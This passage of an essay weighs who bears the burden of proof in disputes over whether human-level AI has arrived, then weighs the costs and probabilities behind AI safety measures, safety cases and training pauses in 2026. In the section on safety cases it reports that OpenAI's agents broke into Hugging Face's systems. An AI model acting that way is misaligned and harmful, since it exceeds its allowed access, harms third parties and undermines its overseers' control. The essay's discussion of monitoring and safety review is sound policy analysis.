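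Chen and his colleagues therefore again have the burden of showing that success on the tasks people have tried predicts success on the rest. They can partly meet it by pointing to the breadth of the evidence. Five independent results with a ratio of 1.6 each have a combined ratio of more than 10. However, results in mathematics, physics and programming are not fully independent if the same kind of training produced them all.

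Maudlin's second objection is that a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but he considers that irrelevant to what "intelligence" means. He may be right about the word, but the table, like Searle's Chinese room, performs as well as a person by assumption, so it would count as human-level AI in terms of capability. Real systems are not look-up tables. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, takes up about 140 gigabytes and was trained on at least 30 times as much text, so it cannot have stored all of it.

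Other critics thought Chen and his colleagues changed their standard partway through. Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, noted that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it "an anthropocentric bias" to include tasks that need a body. An alien speaking to us by radio may well be intelligent, but whether it can do almost all human cognitive tasks depends on whether tasks that combine thought with movement count. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", and objects more to the question than to the answer.

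Will Conner, another reader, made the same kind of complaint about goals. He wrote that a generally intelligent system plausibly must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them. The example of the oracle shows only that something can be intelligent in some sense without doing so, and Chen and his colleagues needed an argument here. But Conner also said that, on this view, language models could never be generally intelligent, and ARC-AGI-3 has since given some reason to doubt that. A player has to work out for itself what to aim for in each game, and Astra did, though this is much less than deciding what to do with one's life.

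### Benchmarks and "real" intelligence

A reply to Chen and his colleagues also appeared in *Nature*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse them of confusing success on benchmarks with general intelligence and of weakening the meaning of AGI. They write that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and they see no evidence that any system has met that standard.

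The historical point has some merit, since flexibility in new situations was central to early definitions such as Legg and Hutter's. But those definitions set no pass mark. Legg and Hutter's scale has no known human level, so nobody can show whether a system has met the original standard.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that developers can train systems for a test. They cite medical studies in which models answered correctly even when essential information was missing, which suggests that the models were exploiting patterns in the questions. The models also became unreliable when the questions changed slightly. Such evidence can meet a sceptic's local burden of proof, because it shows that particular scores overstate particular abilities.

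Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite 2023 studies of how many workplace tasks AI could do, which provide little evidence about the systems of 2026. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, so it cannot show what current systems are unable to do. Low returns at companies that have adopted AI are real evidence, but a capable system can also bring low returns if companies have not yet learned to use it.

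Finally, they argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes, as when pigeons learn to sort photographs by whether they show people. Their main example is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. As they describe it, the models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria, and were confident even when the evidence was sparse or conflicting.

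In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro describes the same study differently. He reports that the models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while the human participants, who were not experts, did no better than chance. He finds it strange to call the more accurate ratings an illusion of knowledge and the less accurate ones an alternative method. His criticism is fair on accuracy, but overconfidence is a fault even in a rater who is usually right, because anyone relying on the ratings needs to know which to doubt. Researchers can measure overconfidence without settling what real judgment is. In an earlier study that Gilestro cites, language models could predict fairly well which of their own answers were correct, so overconfidence may depend on the task.

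### "AGI has arrived"

After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither claimant gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Both lead companies that gain if people believe them, which weakens their testimony. An interested party can make up for this by offering a claim that others can check, but neither did.

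Astra nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test. With the Provider Adapter, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Yet ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, and cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove it. This is consistent with the test's stated purpose, which is to track progress towards systems that learn new skills efficiently. The test can show that a system lacks something people have, but a system that passes may still lack other human abilities.

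The AGI Society, which promotes research on AGI, compared Astra's results with proposed tests ranging from Turing's imitation game to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The society found that no test was generally accepted and that many had not yet been given to Astra. Even for the imitation game, its table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra had mixed results on newer tests of practical work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These figures don't show whether Astra is above or below the human level unless we know how people would do on the same tasks.

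The society also raises the question of what exactly is supposed to be AGI. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to check it. If the proof is correct, it shows what OpenAI's systems can do together, but not that Astra could have found it. A reader responding to the *Nature* comment at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* had gone further, doubting that "an LLM" is one thing with clear boundaries and saying that the burden was on Chen and his colleagues to show that it is. That demand seems excessive, since we can test a specified model with a specified harness, but anyone who claims that human-level AI has arrived should say which combination they mean.

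### What would change the sceptic's mind?

Two papers propose rules for disputes like these. Gilestro writes mainly about sceptics. He describes a "mimicry trap" in which someone decides in advance that a certain kind of being cannot be intelligent, sees it do something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, and dismisses the performance as imitation.

He illustrates it with Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who published a book of poems in 1773. Before publication, eighteen prominent citizens examined her to decide whether she could have written them, a test white poets did not face. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Since her poems already showed skill and learning, nothing she wrote could have changed his mind. Gilestro says the comparison concerns only the form of the reasoning, and that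 the wrongs done to her have no parallel in debates about AI.

To detect the trap, he asks sceptics to imagine that AI keeps improving as it has for five years, and to say at what point they would stop calling it mimicry. Their answer must describe a test that someone could run, and passing it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. They must state the test before the results arrive and accept the outcome if a system passes.

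Sceptics differ greatly by this standard. Gilestro mainly criticises the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who says that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only the form of text. If we accept both claims, language models are not intelligent and no test result could matter. Floridi would need to say what evidence would show that a system was processing meanings.

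Maudlin is harder to classify. When another reader asked whether good enough performance could ever persuade him, he said that output alone could not. But he does allow evidence about how the machine produced the output, so evidence could in principle change his view. He has not said what findings about a machine's workings would be enough, so his opponents can't tell what they would have to show.

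Quattrociocchi and colleagues ask for flexibility, generality and reliability, which researchers can test, but they do not say how much of each would be enough. Elsewhere, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage published a list of ten tasks and agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to this list when he rejected Huang's claim. The list meets Gilestro's demand for a criterion stated in advance, but it does less well at setting a fair bar, because three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. A system that could do only the other seven would fail, as would nearly every living person. The list is a reasonable test of whether AI has become extraordinary, but failing it does not show that a system is below the human level.

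Gilestro concludes that the evidence has shifted the burden of proof, so anyone who flatly denies that language models are intelligent must now argue for that position. He calls this his most contested claim. He accepts that sceptics can reasonably doubt whether a model's words connect to the world or whether benchmarks measure what they should, provided they say what would settle the matter. His conclusion is about whether models have some intelligence, so it places no extra burden on sceptics who deny only that models match people across the full range of abilities.

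### Did the claimant fix the definition first?

In the second paper, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (June 2026) demands more of those who claim that human-level AI has arrived, proposing that a definition of AGI be judged by whether it could settle a public dispute. By this standard, a good definition specifies a test, requires breadth, makes clear whether the system must act on its own initiative, identifies the people the system is compared with, and keeps the same meaning over time. Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote the definition, who decides whether a system meets it, and what they stand to gain.

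The paper applies several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim is a reconstruction of a common argument, not a particular person's statement.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the evidence of 2024–2025 |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Can pass, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
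| Doing most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that systems can replace workers |
| Levels of breadth and skill | "Emerging" AGI, below the level most people mean |
| Matching an educated adult on every main mental ability | Fails, partly because of poor long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Fails |

The claim holds only under the first definition, which lets the claimant choose the tasks. Mentioning a well-educated adult makes the claim sound stronger than it is, because such an adult has many abilities that the chosen tasks leave out. Aguilera Briones concludes only that nobody can judge the claim until the claimant chooses a definition, not that it is false.

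The verdicts are less useful, because the evidence for them is old and Aguilera Briones alone did the scoring. The last verdict relies on ARC Prize (2025), which reported a best competition score of 24% on the second version of ARC, at a cost of 20 cents per task. By the following March, systems with larger budgets had almost reached the maximum on that version. Given those results and Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, someone applying this definition today might well reach a different verdict, depending on the pass mark, which the definition does not specify.

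Chen and his colleagues meet the criteria better than the reconstructed claim does in one respect, because they say openly that a system need not set its own goals. They also require breadth. But they published their tiers of evidence together with the verdict that models had reached two of them, so the tiers were not a prediction that could have failed. Huang and Brockman did not offer a definition. Brockman could have argued that Astra meets OpenAI's definition, but he would then have needed evidence about economically valuable work, a heavier burden than stating his personal opinion.

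### When changing the test is fair

Each side accuses the other of changing the criteria for intelligence to suit its case. Sceptics once treated chess, Go and the Turing test as signs of real intelligence, but lost interest in them once machines succeeded. Those who say human-level AI has arrived no longer require embodiment, independent goals or efficient learning.

Changing the test for machine intelligence can be justified. After Deep Blue's victory, people realized they had overestimated what a win at chess would prove. ARC Prize has replaced its test twice, but it announced each new version publicly and numbered it so that scores on different versions could be told apart. A change is unfair when someone counts one result of a test but ignores the opposite result.

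In probability theory, a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold after a test, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. Suppose that in March 2026 a sceptic gave human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. She was 90% sure that no system would pass 60% on ARC-AGI-3 by September, and planned to lower her estimate to 15% if none did. Then a success must raise it to 65%, because 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65% = 20%. If she would go no higher than 25%, a failure should have lowered her estimate only to about 19.4%. So if she dismisses Astra's score as "just a benchmark", she cannot consistently have treated the earlier failures as important evidence.

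The same rule applies to those who say that human-level AI is already here. Chen and his colleagues made their claim in February 2026. In March the best available system scored 0.50% on a set of games that people could solve without instructions. Anyone who counts Astra's success in September as evidence that human-level AI has arrived should accept that the March result was evidence against the February claim. Chen and his colleagues could reply that they said only "almost all" cognitive tasks, but they had not said beforehand how many exceptions they would allow.

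## How the costs of error change the burden

Someone who gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within five years does not expect it by then, but she may still be right to prepare for it, just as people who do not expect a fire are right to insure their houses. Whether to prepare depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the probability.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a government is considering a measure that would help if human-level AI arrived within five years. Let p be the probability that it arrives by then, C the cost of the measure, and L the loss that the measure would avoid if it does arrive. The government pays C whatever happens but avoids L only with probability p, so the measure saves p × L on average. It is worth taking when:

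p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L.

L is an average, because human-level AI might arrive and do no harm. If it would do serious harm in one case out of ten, and the measure would save $20 billion in that case, L is $2 billion. L includes only what the government would lose by waiting. If it could prepare just as well next year, when it will know more, L is very small.

The figures in this table are only illustrative.

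| Measure | Cost (C) | Loss avoided (L) | Threshold (C/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small team that inspects the most capable systems and writes an emergency plan | $10 million | $2 billion | 0.5% |
| A five-year ban on training more capable systems | $400 billion | $1 trillion | 40% |

At a probability of 5%, the team saves $100 million on average and costs $10 million, while the ban saves $50 billion and costs $400 billion. Someone who accepts that probability should therefore support the team without further evidence, but should oppose the ban unless she sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least about 13. The team will probably turn out to be unnecessary, and at a probability of 0.5% it would be unnecessary 199 times out of 200. Funding it is still a good policy if the figures are right.

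A doctoral researcher commenting on Marcus's blog recommended working out the thresholds for particular decisions before arguing about the probability of catastrophe. A sceptic at 0.1%, like the one on the effective altruists' forum, would reject both measures, while Abram, at 60%, would support both. Everyone between 0.5% and 40% would support the same measure and reject the other, so for these decisions they have no reason to argue about whose estimate is more accurate.

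### "We do not know, so it will be fine"

People who think it should take little evidence to justify preparing for strong AI often point out that uncertainty doesn't make us safe. In 2023 Scott Alexander coined the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the inference that because nobody can predict how a situation will go, it will go well. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* criticizes the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw what the printing press would bring when it first appeared. Cowen called catastrophe from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

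Alexander considered three ways to make this into a good argument. The first is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so the base rate is low. He replied that the base rate depends on the reference class. By his count, people have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, and none of them wiped out humanity. But about a dozen times, one of our ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, and each time the new species replaced the old one. The risk seems near 0% if AI is classed with the inventions and near 100% if it is classed with the more intelligent species.

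In the second version, disaster is given a probability of 1% because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, but adding harmless possibilities to the list does not make the ship any safer. In the third version, anything unproven is given a probability of zero. He compared this to doctors who, early in the coronavirus pandemic, took the lack of studies on whether the virus spread between people as a reason to think it did not.

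These replies are sound, but the rule Alexander offers instead is flawed. He says someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. A person who knew nothing about when human-level AI will arrive would then have to give 50% to the 2030s, 50% to the 2040s and 50% to any later date, which adds up to 150%. His rule depends on an arbitrary division of the possibilities, which is the fault he had just criticised in the second version.

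Cowen also made two points that do not depend on the fallacy. First, destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt, so people who argue about AI for long enough will become too pessimistic. This is a reason to lower p, and Alexander does not answer it. Second, going ahead with fire was good on balance, despite the burns. This is a reason to raise C, since preparing by holding a technology back means losing its benefits.

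Uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive leaves some probability that it will arrive soon. Arguing that there is no need to prepare yet because nobody knows the date is therefore an instance of the fallacy. For someone who knows only that AGI will take between one and a hundred years, even the lower of the two earlier estimates gives a 4% chance that it will arrive within five. That is far above the threshold for the small team.

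OpenAI uses a fairly low bar of this kind to decide which dangers to prepare for. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be plausible, though not necessarily probable. The risk must also be measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The last condition matters because nobody can wait for more evidence about a harm that is sudden or irreversible.

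### The precautionary principle

Some people would assign the burden of proof by a general rule instead of estimating the harm each error would do. Under the precautionary principle, as Pigliucci and Boudry describe it, if people suspect that an action or policy is harmful, the burden falls on those who believe it is not. People who apply the principle treat the status quo as the less harmful option.

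The status quo in AI is hard to identify. Each new system is more capable than any before it, so training one looks like a new action that might be harmful. But developers have been training more capable systems every few months for years, so a ban would also be a new policy that people suspect of being harmful. The principle therefore puts the burden on whichever side is described as proposing a change, much as the rule about "positive" claims did. The cost threshold avoids this problem because it compares the two options regardless of which is new.

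### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the p in the formula. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk, by which they mostly mean the risk that AI causes human extinction.

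A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. She can also calculate it from a theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from physics how often large ones should occur, but AI has no comparable theory. Otherwise she can only use her own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a guess. They cite a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022 in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, at least a hundred times as high as the lowest quarter of the superforecasters did.

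A good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. Showing reliably that she was the worse forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts, even with a scoring rule that heavily penalizes extreme mistakes.

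Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument is that a democratic state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricted the open release of AI models, for example, would have to explain to people who benefit from open models why they should lose that benefit because of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" and place it on those who want restrictions. They favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

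One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. They promised to argue for this later, but the claim needs the same kind of support they ask of others. The reader added that good policies should also help if the risk is high. A government that declines to act is treating p as lower than C/L, whether or not it states an estimate.

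Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that coercion requires justification in a way that leaving people alone does not. That is a serious reason to count lost freedom as part of C, and perhaps to give it extra weight. But C is still finite, and the people a disaster would harm have not agreed to the risk either.

The unreliability of the estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. Nearly all the tournament's estimates are too low to justify a measure with a threshold of 20%, and most are high enough to justify one with a threshold of 0.1%. Whether a measure with a threshold of 1% is justified depends on which forecaster is used, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in that case.

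They think forecasters can usefully predict AI milestones, and they accepted Metaculus's 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They said that if they took this forecast at face value, they would want the safe arrival of AGI to be a global priority. They do not take it at face value because the question defines parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Much of their disagreement about the date of human-level AI is therefore about definitions.

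### False alarms and Pascal's wager

A low bar guarantees many false alarms. If a government took a hundred cheap measures against a hundred improbable dangers, the total might be expensive. People also stop listening to warnings that come to nothing, which makes the next warning less useful. A defender of the low bar can reply that C should include these effects, and that each measure must still pass the test once it does. This is right in principle, but lost trust is much harder to estimate than a direct expense such as an inspector's salary.

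The low bar can also lead to absurd results if L has no limit. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if his existence is very improbable, because believers may gain eternal happiness and unbelievers risk eternal damnation. If L is infinite, C/L is zero, and any probability above zero meets the bar. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in people who count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever live and conclude that preventing it must always come first.

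Pigliucci and Boudry question the penalty Pascal assigned to unbelief, since a god might forgive those who doubted, or even congratulate them on their critical thinking. The losses assumed in arguments about AI can be questioned in the same way. If slowing AI down delayed a technology that would have prevented some other catastrophe, the delay might also mean the loss of everyone who would ever have lived. When both sides can claim unlimited stakes, we cannot use the formula to choose between them.

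Those who want to prepare can answer the comparison with Pascal by counting only the people now alive. At the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, the expected loss would be about 30 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people, which is serious even without infinite stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, but they reject the percentages. The comparison is therefore fair against someone who relies on a tiny probability and an enormous loss, but not against someone with good evidence for a 1% risk.

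### Who had to show safety in 2026

In many dangerous industries, operators must make a safety case for a system before running it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Under a strict version of this rule, developers could not proceed with a system until its safety case was convincing, even if nobody had shown that the system was dangerous.

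In June 2026, OpenAI wanted federal evaluators to test leading models and recommend safeguards, but not to have the power to block a release, according to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended. It also told staff to pause any activity that set off a serious security alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, so doubt counted against continuing. The company said that its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing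 used by the monitored models.

On 28 September OpenAI extended this approach to all its most advanced reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any such run. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

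The Chinese press report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI would judge these arguments. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Suppose three reviewers worked independently, and each would wrongly veto a safe run 10% of the time and wrongly pass a dangerous one 30% of the time. They would stop about 27% of safe runs but let through fewer than 3% of dangerous ones. Such a rule makes sense only if a dangerous run would do much more harm than a delay. But the reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because they all work for the company that wants to train the model.

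By 18 November OpenAI said it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) admits that these requirements slow releases. On 30 November its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report, notes that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits, and that outsiders cannot check the perplexity figures OpenAI published.

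Amodei published a legislative proposal the same day. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants governments to be able to stop the training or use of a model in two situations. The first is when the model poses an unacceptable risk to society, which the authorities would presumably have to establish. The second is when the model reaches a certain level of capability and its developer has not met the matching safety standard, which puts the burden on the developer. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

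### Those who reject a slowdown

Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian press report from October, names the Trump administration and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, among the opponents of a slowdown. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has argued that rules should be lighter because China could catch up, and has warned that strict ones could slow American progress. In terms of the threshold, he is saying that C is large. If a delay also let a less careful developer take the lead, and so caused more harm than it prevented, L would be negative and no probability of human-level AI would justify the delay.

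Amodei accepts part of this argument. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Amodei would protect the rest by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Much of his disagreement with Trump is therefore about whether such controls would work well enough for American companies to slow down without losing their lead, and neither man can settle that by demanding proof from the other.

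All these rules concern safety, not when human-level AI will arrive. A developer can fail to show that a training run is safe even if human-level AI is decades away, because a system far below human level in most respects could still break into other companies' computers. A developer could also make an excellent safety case for a human-level system.

### Acting on a claim and believing it

A low bar for acting on a claim is not evidence that the claim is true. The person who gave human-level AI a 5% chance and supported the small team should still give it 5% after the government has hired the team. Someone who cites OpenAI's pauses as proof that human-level AI is near would have to show that the company would probably not have paused if such AI were far off. But a company that fears another break-in has reason to pause either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Opponents of a slowdown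 can make the opposite mistake. The drawbacks of a ban may outweigh its benefits at a probability of 5%, or even 30%, but they are no reason to lower either figure.
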